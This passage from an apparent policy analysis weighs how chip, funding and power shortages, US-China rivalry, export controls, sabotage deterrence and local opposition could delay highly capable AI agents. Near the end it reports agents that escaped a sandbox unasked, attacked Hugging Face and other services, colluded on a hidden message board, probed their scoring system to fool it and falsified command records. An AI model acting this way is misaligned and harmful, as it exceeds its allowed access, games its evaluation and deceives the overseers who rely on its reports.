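Without such an acceleration, AI agents doing research would reduce the effect of a compute shortage but not eliminate it. In one version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, human researchers contribute about two thirds of research effort and their number grows by 60% a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If agents made the research workforce grow fourfold a year instead, the slowdown would be about a third. Even that is optimistic, because agents also need chips, so a shortage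 would limit how many a company could run.

### When lost time is made up afterwards

Even a severe cut may cause only a temporary delay if it creates an overhang, a stock of unused chips, money or ideas that piles up during the interruption and allows fast catch-up afterwards. In the Whitfill model, the long-run horizon depends on how much compute developers have, so the delay ends only if compute returns to the level it would otherwise have reached, not just to its old rate of growth.

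If a war destroyed chip plants, and computing power stopped growing for a year before resuming its old growth rate, agents would stay about a year behind where they would otherwise have been. Developers could catch up only if they then added computing power faster than they would have without the war.

If companies stopped all training and experiments for a year but kept adding chips, using them to serve customers in the meantime, they would restart with as much compute for training as if they had never stopped. They would lack only a year of algorithmic progress. At the restart, agents would be about six months behind, based on the estimates above and assuming that the stock of chips more than triples each year. A year later they would be only one to three months behind, because experiments on the much larger stock of chips would soon outweigh the missed ones. The proposed hardwired pause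 would therefore stop the production of training chips as well as training.

Algorithmic ideas can also accumulate during a chip shortage. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the amount of training compute. Researchers who kept working through a shortage would then see little benefit until it ended, but the first large training run afterwards would use several years' worth of ideas at once. This effect might be smaller in practice. Researchers may have developed methods that suit huge training runs because they knew such runs were coming, and in a shortage they would probably look for methods that suit the chips they had.

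The delay from a financial crash would fall between those from the war and the pause. Chip plants, buildings and grid connections would survive, and new owners could buy them cheaply, as happened with the fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies laid before the crash of 2001. But unlike cables, which last for decades, processors go out of date within a few years. About 75% of Microsoft's capital spending now goes on short-lived equipment such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). The longer a slump lasted, the less of the equipment bought before it would be worth using.

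### How much the companies are spending, and borrowing

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, whereas a year before they had $36.4 billion left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which draws on the Financial Times. Meta's shortfall was its first since it went public in 2012.

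Debt covers part of the gap between what the companies spend and what they bring in. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The article also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they will bring in.

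The four biggest spenders lost nearly $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, more than half of it at Alphabet. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the large data-centre companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only 16% wanted companies in general to increase capital spending.

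So far the four companies have not cut their plans by much. Their forecasts of 2026 spending totalled $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because outside firms had delivered computing capacity late, while Meta raised the bottom of its range. Alphabet expects to spend over $300 billion in 2027, compared with about $200 billion in 2026. It would struggle to change its plans quickly because, by the end of September, it had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, UDN reports. Customers also seem willing to keep paying. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies over the summer, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

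A crash would more likely begin with weaker borrowers. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing to Microsoft and others, rely heavily on loans, and investors worry that rising interest rates will make those loans too expensive or that lenders will lend less. Oracle has told investors that its spending will peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and then fall. It seems quite likely that one company will cut spending in the next year, but much less likely that the whole industry's spending will fall, because the four largest companies have profitable businesses outside AI. Large commitments make a sudden stop less likely but would make one more painful, because companies would have to keep paying for chips they no longer wanted.

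Even a general cut in spending would slow the growth of compute without reversing it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year, so chips from the latest year make up 70% of it. If spending stayed flat the following year and a dollar bought 40% more computing than before, the stock would still nearly double, and in the Whitfill model the horizon would grow at a little under 60% of its former rate. If spending halved instead, the stock would grow by about 50% and the horizon at about a third of its former rate. A slump would have to be deep and last several years to delay month-long agents beyond the end of the decade.

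### Electricity

Electricity shortages take longer to resolve than funding shortages, and a market recovery would not end them. A leading AI processor, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws about two kilowatts, so a one-gigawatt site can run about half a million of them. A gigawatt is enough for about 750,000 American homes, and Oracle alone plans to add seven gigawatts over the next few years. A new gigawatt-scale grid connection can take years, as can the power stations and transmission lines needed to supply it. Some developers have installed gas turbines next to their data centres to avoid the wait, but there is a waiting list for turbines too. Local opposition has also stopped some projects.

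If processors do about 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, keeping compute growing 3.3-fold a year requires about 2.4 times as much electricity for AI every year. Nobody can expand supply at that rate for long. If the industry could obtain only 50% more electricity each year, compute would grow about 2.1-fold a year, and the horizon would grow at about 60% of its former rate. Going from Mythos Preview's horizon of 17.4 hours to a horizon of a month would then take about 22 months instead of 14.

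Developers could protect research for a while by giving it electricity that now serves customers, though they would lose revenue that pays for the next data centre. They could also build where power is easier to get, such as the Gulf states, and accept the risk of war there. A power shortage alone would not stop companies from buying chips, and any chips they could not yet power would be ready to use as soon as the grid caught up.

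## Whether one country can slow down without being overtaken

A government could limit its own developers' access to chips, which would cause much the same delay as a shortage. The usual objection in Washington is that China would carry on and take the lead. Whether that happens depends on what each country expects to gain by racing, how far ahead America is, and what keeps it ahead.

### When racing is the best move

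Suppose the United States and China each choose either to race or to slow down. If both slow, AI arrives later and they share the benefits, which is worth 6 to each. If both race, they spend heavily and neither gets a lasting lead, so each gets 3. A country that races alone gets 8, and the one it leaves behind gets nothing. Let *p* be the chance that racing, by one country or both, causes a catastrophe that costs each of them 20. A country's expected payoffs are then:

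| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 6 | −20*p* |
| **Race** | 8 − 20*p* | 3 − 20*p* |

When *p* is zero, racing is better whatever the rival does, because a country gets 8 instead of 6 if the rival slows and 3 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 3, though both could have had 6 by slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to slow are worth little because each country gains by breaking them.

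Once *p* passes 10%, racing alone is worth less than 6, so a country that expects its rival to slow would rather slow too. This is an assurance game. Racing remains the best answer to a rival who races, so the players can still get stuck in a race that both fear. A country that puts the chance of its rival slowing at *r* should slow if *r* is above 3 ÷ (1 + 20*p*). This threshold is 60% when *p* is 20%, and 27% when *p* is 50%. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. In this model, the confidence needed falls as the danger grows.

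Grace's game changes from one kind to the other in the same way, but at a higher level of danger.

Slowing down alone makes sense only for a country that thinks two racers are much more dangerous than one, perhaps because developers with a close rival skimp on safety. With these numbers, the second racer would have to raise the chance of catastrophe by more than 15 percentage points.

One side's fear isn't enough to prevent a race. If Americans put *p* at 30% and the Chinese put it at 5%, China will race, and America's best reply is to race too. In September 2026, both governments talked as if they thought *p* was small. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026) reports that President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, wins!" and that a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering".

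The table also treats slowing as all or nothing, but a country that is ahead can slow a little and stay ahead.

### How far behind China is

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. This means that the best Chinese models score about what the best American ones scored seven months earlier. China would not necessarily need seven months to reach today's American level. Estimating that time requires a forecast, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

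ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated in December 2026 that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind the leaders, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't draft. Drafting, a term from cycling, means making progress more easily by staying close behind the leader. Much of it is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Followers can also buy training data months later for a fraction of the price, hear which techniques worked, or steal secrets.

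Distillation happens on a large scale. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The article also describes an experiment in which DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

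The 13-month figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a think-tank in Washington. It estimated that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should put the American developers about 13 months ahead. The institute also estimated that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

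These estimates are rough, and the true lead may be larger. Epoch AI dates models by public release, but American companies often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead to account for this.

### What slowing would cost

If a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, each of its four doublings adds a little over three months, so a company with half as much compute as a rival is only about three months behind. The gap is this short because the industry's stock of chips doubles about every seven months and algorithms improve at the same time.

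A separate estimate gives a similar answer. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every 2 to 2.9 months. A company with half its rival's chips could therefore use better algorithms to match the rival's current capabilities 2 to 2.9 months later.

If the American government made its companies halve their compute, the lead would shrink by about three months at most. How much of the lead remained would depend on how drafting works. If drafting always recovers half the gap, it would recover fewer months as the gap narrowed, but if it always recovers 6.5 months, China would catch up sooner.

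| American compute | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting is worth 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Halved | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Quartered | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

The second assumption seems more realistic when the gap is small, since a follower can't copy what the leader hasn't yet made. On either assumption, the United States could give up half its compute and stay ahead. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' inputs would erase a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it, and that the United States could therefore regulate without waiting for China.

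Most safety rules would cost far less than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of concrete proposals at 1 to 2%. If that means 1 to 2% of compute, the lead would shrink by one to three days.

A limit on compute growth reduces a country's lead more than a single cut does, because the loss accumulates. If American compute stopped growing while China's kept multiplying by 3.3 a year, America would lose about five and a half months of its lead every year. A complete stop to frontier training would be worse. At its usual pace China would reach the American frontier in 6.5 months, or in about 13 if it could not learn from American models. The true figure would lie between the two, since Chinese developers could keep learning from American models until they caught up.

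Companies could also keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing their models. If learning from released American models saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies delayed releases by an extra six months, Chinese developers would be learning from models about six months older. The gap between the best models in each country might stay the same or widen. The delay would give people time to test models, but it would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies.

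### Where the estimate could be wrong

The three-month figure is an average from a period of fairly steady progress. If agents sharply speed up AI research, three months could separate two very different levels of capability. A rule that stopped American companies from using agents in research would then shrink their lead more than any other kind of slowdown, because Chinese developers are closest to the frontier in coding, the skill such agents need most. However, a country with a sixteenth of the chips can run only about a sixteenth as many agents.

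The gap between Chinese and American models also doesn't reflect this difference in scale. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (April 2025), Heim predicted that China would match American models that year and argued that this would matter less than people feared. He compared compute to factory equipment, since a company with few production lines can still make one excellent product but can't make many.

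Distilling American models may soon get harder. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI says testers' success at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If these measures last, America could slow down more without being overtaken. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimated in late November that America's lead could reach nine months. But Chinese resellers still offer access to American models through foreign proxies. Users can also still see a coding agent's actions when its reasoning is hidden, so developers can train on those actions.

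Some Chinese developers think copying has held them back. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, and the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that he did so partly because he believed copying lets a follower catch up but never overtake. If the American frontier stopped moving, Chinese companies might lose their sense of direction, or they might be forced to do the original research that would let them overtake. Nobody can tell which from the present evidence, because they have never had to work without a leader to follow.

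A larger lead over China might not make the US government more willing to slow down. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and wants tighter chip controls to widen the gap. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks fear of losing makes people focus on Chinese strengths that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but industry uses nearly two thirds of it, and power can't make up for missing chips. China also trains many researchers, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

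At the September summit, Trump said the American lead was "at least a year", about twice what Epoch AI measures, and gave it as a reason not to slow down.

### What export controls did

American export controls on China are the closest thing to a test of how much a compute shortage slows a country down. The American and Dutch governments have kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019. The United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips in 2022, and of the fast memory they need in December 2024.

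The controls have kept Chinese AI chip production very small. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will make only 1 to 2% as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States, according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited by the Hudson Institute. Limited domestic memory production is one reason. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year used Chinese-made memory, and only a fifth of one recent type made by the Chinese manufacturer CXMT is usable.

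China has much more compute than it produces, because export controls left gaps. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. DeepSeek's early success relied on chips that Nvidia had adjusted to fit just inside the 2022 limits. A proxy company got TSMC to make about three million chip dies for Huawei, equivalent to roughly a million H100s. Chinese companies could also legally rent servers abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing with training data on hard drives in their suitcases to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers.

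Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute at the time. The Institute for Progress now puts smuggled chips at a fifth of China's compute and rented chips at nearly a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Enforcement works where governments try it. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

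In November 2026 the American government moved to restrict Chinese companies' renting of advanced chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send these chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as about 750 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. Tencent's president has told analysts that its model training will slow. Small companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are more exposed because they must keep releasing models to raise money.

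Chip scarcity also had an effect that Washington didn't want. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the controls probably prompted some of DeepSeek's gains in efficiency. But the more efficient methods spread to American companies too, and companies with more chips can run more experiments, so the gains probably haven't narrowed the gap by much.

The push towards Chinese chips may matter more in the long run. Huawei took a fifth of China's market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. The bank UBS expects Chinese manufacturers to supply nearly 90% of the market in 2028, while TrendForce (2026) expects them to take almost that share of high-end chips this year. Because chips are scarce in China, a large share of the market can still be a small number of chips. But Beijing wants self-sufficiency enough to accept a shortage now, and when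 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful though older chip, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying.

After four years of chip controls, China has a sixteenth of America's compute at the frontier and is about seven months behind. This very large handicap has given America only a fairly short lead, which suggests that a much smaller limit on American compute would set it back little. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese companies are also poorer and had a leader to follow. The six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would have bought fewer chips even without controls. America would also have a leader to follow if China overtook it. Most Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, but they might stop once they were ahead.

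### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026, two weeks after Amodei called for an agreement with China on the pace of AI. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which is to meet by November. Trump ruled out a slowdown, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

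Before the next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. The same day, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that might constrain it.

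Little has happened since. According to The Free Press Journal, it was unclear by early December whether the dialogue and the incident channel were working. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Senior Chinese figures have rejected a slowdown as firmly as Trump has. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount." He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a government-linked AI strategy institute, said that evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests, but he wanted incident reporting to be compulsory.

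Kendra Schaefer, a researcher at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks it's a mistake to read this as indifference. In the firm's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she argues that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. Beijing has also slowed its companies before. In 2023 they held back new models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*. The regulators were mainly worried about political content, so this is evidence that Beijing will accept delay for its own reasons, but weaker evidence that it would do so for Amodei's.

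The payoff table helps explain why Chinese observers see the American proposals as a trick. It gives both countries 6 if both slow, but a slowdown that starts today would keep China about seven months behind. If China values that outcome at 4, it will prefer a joint slowdown to racing alone only when it thinks *p* is above 20%, double the American threshold. American policy makes this worse. The new rule on rented chips came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to it. Amodei wants to widen the American lead and also to reach an agreement with Beijing. A wider lead makes it safer for America to slow alone but gives China less reason to sign an agreement. A deal that China would accept might have to include chips.

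### What checking an agreement would require

Wagman, who led work on money-laundering risks at the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, suggests that the two governments agree on when to slow down, without limiting the general speed of AI. They would choose early warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does, or systems that try to manipulate their own evaluations. If those signs appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, both would slow or stop specified kinds of work. Neither side would have to trust the other or share its values. Wagman doesn't expect perfect verification, but cheating would have to be detectable and have serious enough consequences to make compliance the better choice.

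The payoff table suggests how often inspectors might need to catch cheating. Suppose that they catch a cheating country with probability *q*, and that the other country then starts racing too, which cuts the cheating country's payoff from 8 to 3. If neither country fears a catastrophe, both do better by complying when *q* is above 40%. If they put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, *q* only needs to be above 20%. Inspectors who miss most violations could therefore be enough to keep slightly worried governments complying.

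America's lead gives inspectors more time to detect Chinese cheating. If American developers stopped all training while China secretly continued, China would need at least six months to catch up, so America would still have time to respond if inspectors discovered this within three or four months. Undetected American cheating would put China further behind, so China may ask for stricter checks than America does.

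The first practical problem for a treaty is counting chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled. The gap is more than a million chips, and outsiders don't know where they are or whether they exist. By Fithian's estimate of what OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, those chips would be enough for two such runs at once, even if each of OpenAI's chips was worth five H100s. A treaty would need a better count than American investigators have produced in four years of looking for smugglers, though it would also require Beijing's help, which the investigators did not have. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips, which would help with new ones.

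Limits on automated research would be harder to check, because a data centre full of agents answering customers may look much like one full of agents doing AI research. Inspectors would need access to staff messages and work logs, as AI Frontiers proposes, and a Chinese inspector with that access at OpenAI would be well placed to help Chinese companies keep up by copying its methods.

The two sides would also need common definitions. Gong wants them to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which ones each must report. This is the least ambitious part of any agreement and probably the best place to start, because a country that reports its incidents honestly gives its rival some reason to believe its other reports. But Schaefer expects that after a serious AI incident Beijing would keep the details to itself, as it did with Covid-19.

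### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival states might stop racing without any agreement if each threatened to sabotage the other's attempt to win. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. A state that built superintelligence first might dominate every other state, or lose control of the system and endanger them all, so its rivals would have strong reasons to stop it beforehand. They could begin by spying, then covertly interfere with training runs and launch cyberattacks on power supplies, and as a last resort bomb data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to get there first. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it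 already exists.

In the payoff table, the threat reduces the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff falls from 8 to below 6, each country prefers to slow when its rival does, even if neither believes that AI is dangerous. The theory therefore depends on governments fearing each other's success more than AI itself, which fairly describes what Trump and Xi have said in public.

The nuclear analogy has drawn the most criticism, including from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in a commentary the same year. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked, and an attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Here, a state would threaten to attack first, in response to research. Nobody has defined when ordinary progress becomes an attempt at dominance, and the most important steps might be algorithmic ideas that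 a rival couldn't see from outside. A government could therefore start a needless conflict by striking too early, or wait for certainty and act too late.

Sabotage may also achieve less than it appears to. On the estimates above, destroying half of a country's compute would set it back by about three months, and destroying three quarters by six or seven. Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf had little effect on the industry. A saboteur would need to strike repeatedly, while its rival dispersed and hid its data centres and had strong reason to race harder. Attacks on Taiwan's chip plants would do lasting damage but would mean a war.

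The theory depends most on China's willingness to try to stop American advances, because the country that is behind has the most to fear from the other's success. But China also gains a lot from American models, because its companies can copy each advance within months. While they can do that, Beijing has less reason to risk a war to prevent the next one. That could change if AI research became automated and American companies kept the results to themselves.

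Threats of sabotage could still help by making inspections more attractive, since a country that lets its rival see what it is training has less to fear from a mistaken attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states make their intentions clear and build data centres far from cities. So far there is little public sign of the deterrence they describe. OpenAI has publicly announced a plan for an automated AI researcher, which comes close to the kind of project that a rival would try to stop under their theory. But the public complaints from Chinese officials in 2026 were about chip controls and American calls to slow down.

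## Whether public opposition and law are changing the course

Trump and Xi refused to slow AI down, but American voters, town councils and European regulators can obstruct developers without either president's consent. To change the path to highly capable agents, these groups would have to leave developers with less compute, prevent some training, or keep agents off the market. Much of what they did in 2026 had none of these effects.

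### What Americans say they want

A steady majority of Americans think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. The share who said "too fast" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

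YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a week before it was published. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and many more wanted to slow it down, but most also thought America had to develop it faster than China. America could slow down and still stay ahead if it has some lead to spare, as it probably does, but politicians can cite either finding without the other.

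Opinion was about as negative before OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' systems in July. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a figure of 63% for February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% on a similar question in May. The polls aren't strictly comparable, because Pew let people say they were not sure and 16% did. Still, the summer's events don't seem to have changed many people's minds about whether AI is advancing too quickly.

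It is less clear that AI decides votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in the November midterms. But Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) reports that data centres were not among the top issues for most voters, who cared more about the cost of living. Both can be true, because a voter can give weight to many issues. Voters who wanted slower AI development also had no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

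Candidates acted as if data centres mattered to voters. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and David Crowley, the Democrat who won the governorship of Wisconsin, dropped his opposition to a moratorium after his Republican opponent attacked him over it. AI probably decided few races by itself, but it changed what the winners promised to do.

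### Data centres blocked, delayed or moved

Opposition to data centres is the part of the backlash that could limit the computing power available for AI development. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. That roughly matches the total for all of 2025. In the second quarter the figures fell to 45 projects and $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

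That makes 120 projects and almost $200 billion in six months, but the loss of compute was much smaller than these totals suggest. They include postponed projects as well as cancelled ones, a project's price covers several years of spending, and a developer refused by one county can apply to another. Data centre capacity under construction in America rose by 48% between December and June, according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, cited in The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). Capacity might have risen faster without the protests, but until the middle of the year opponents seem to have moved more construction than they prevented.

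Most opponents of data centres object to higher electricity bills, noise, and the loss of water and farmland rather than to AI agents. Companies can often address these objections without cutting back on AI training. Meta recently agreed to buy seven gigawatts of power for a data centre in Louisiana, and the utility, Entergy, says Meta's payments will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. If Entergy is right, those customers will be better off without Meta having to reduce its computing power.

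Local governments have nonetheless gone beyond asking for better terms and paused data centre development altogether. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) reported such pauses in towns or counties in at least fourteen states by December 2025. In early 2026 legislators in fourteen states proposed statewide moratoria, and Maine came within one House vote of passing the first.

On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Using a slightly longer list of measures, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes, 77% of them for restrictions, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, written for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union. The contests were small, averaging about 6,000 votes each.

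Many of the measures are also narrow. Some last only 180 days, and others apply only to sites that draw more than a set amount of power, typically 25 megawatts, which is enough for about 12,500 leading AI processors. A cap at that level keeps a frontier training site out of a town, but state law often protects projects that already have approval. Limits on new building may also raise the rents that existing data centres can charge, according to the National Law Review. Companies that secured their sites early could therefore gain from the backlash, while later rivals pay more.

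### What the midterms changed

The new governors could matter more than the ballot measures. Democrats took at least five governorships from Republicans, in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada. The National calculates that these states hold 37% of America's planned data centre capacity, including 22.8% in Texas. The incoming governors of Texas, Georgia and Ohio have promised to pause construction of large data centres. Governors appoint the officials who regulate utilities, and they influence tax incentives, although local authorities keep important planning powers.

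In Texas the change of party may matter less than it appears to, because Greg Abbott, the outgoing Republican governor, had already paused new data centre connections to the grid during an audit. Gordon Johnson, who runs the investment adviser GLJ Research, said in CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* that Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, need only leave that pause in place, and that her win could hold up 13 gigawatts of data centre capacity. At two kilowatts per chip, that would power about 6.5 million chips.

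If all five states permanently stopped every planned data centre and nobody built replacements elsewhere, the world would add 37% less AI compute each year, and the total stock would grow about 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, this would lengthen the wait for agents that complete month-long tasks from 14 months to 19. The real delay should be much smaller, because other states and countries would take some of the projects, and sites already under construction would still open.

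Even a company short of power could probably supply its largest training runs, since a one-gigawatt site holds up to five times as many processors as Fithian's minimum estimate for training GPT-6 Astra. Stephen Dover, chief market strategist at the fund manager Franklin Templeton, told CBS News that the results would slow construction, with expansion "tempered a bit, but probably not a lot".

### How a shock opens a chance for policy

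Voters can block a building in their own county, but only legislatures and regulators can restrict training or release. Political scientists have studied when an accident leads lawmakers and regulators to act. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) describes focusing events, which are sudden and rare, cause harm or show that greater harm is possible, and become known to the public and officials at about the same time. Groups that have been losing an argument can use such an event to reopen it.

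John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain why many of these openings produce no law. A new law needs a problem people care about, a worked-out proposal, and politicians with a reason to act, and the three rarely coincide for long. They coincided after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had failed for about fourteen years to agree on who should pay for oil spills, but within seventeen months of the accident it passed a law that settled the question and required new tankers to have double hulls.

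The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, is AI's nearest equivalent so far. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that agents had, without being asked to, broken out, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems. They had also used exposed login details to enter accounts on four other services, though OpenAI found no evidence of wider damage there.

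METR, with a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They found, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), that more than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently had communicated through an unauthorised message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the system that scored their work operated so that they could fool it. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified some record of the commands they ran.

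The incident did little damage, so it fits Birkland's definition mostly because of the harm it showed to be possible. Amodei estimated that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Forecasts like this are easier to dismiss than visible damage such as an oil spill. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

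Two of Kingdon's three conditions were in place. The public was paying attention to the problem, and proposals existed, including the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced models that members of the House introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The third condition was not met because the president was unwilling to sign a strict law and Congress did not have time to write one before the elections.

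### What followed the attack

Companies responded fastest. Besides the pauses in training, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). This is the clearest case in 2026 of the incident's aftermath keeping an agent off the market. The effect lasted about a month, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

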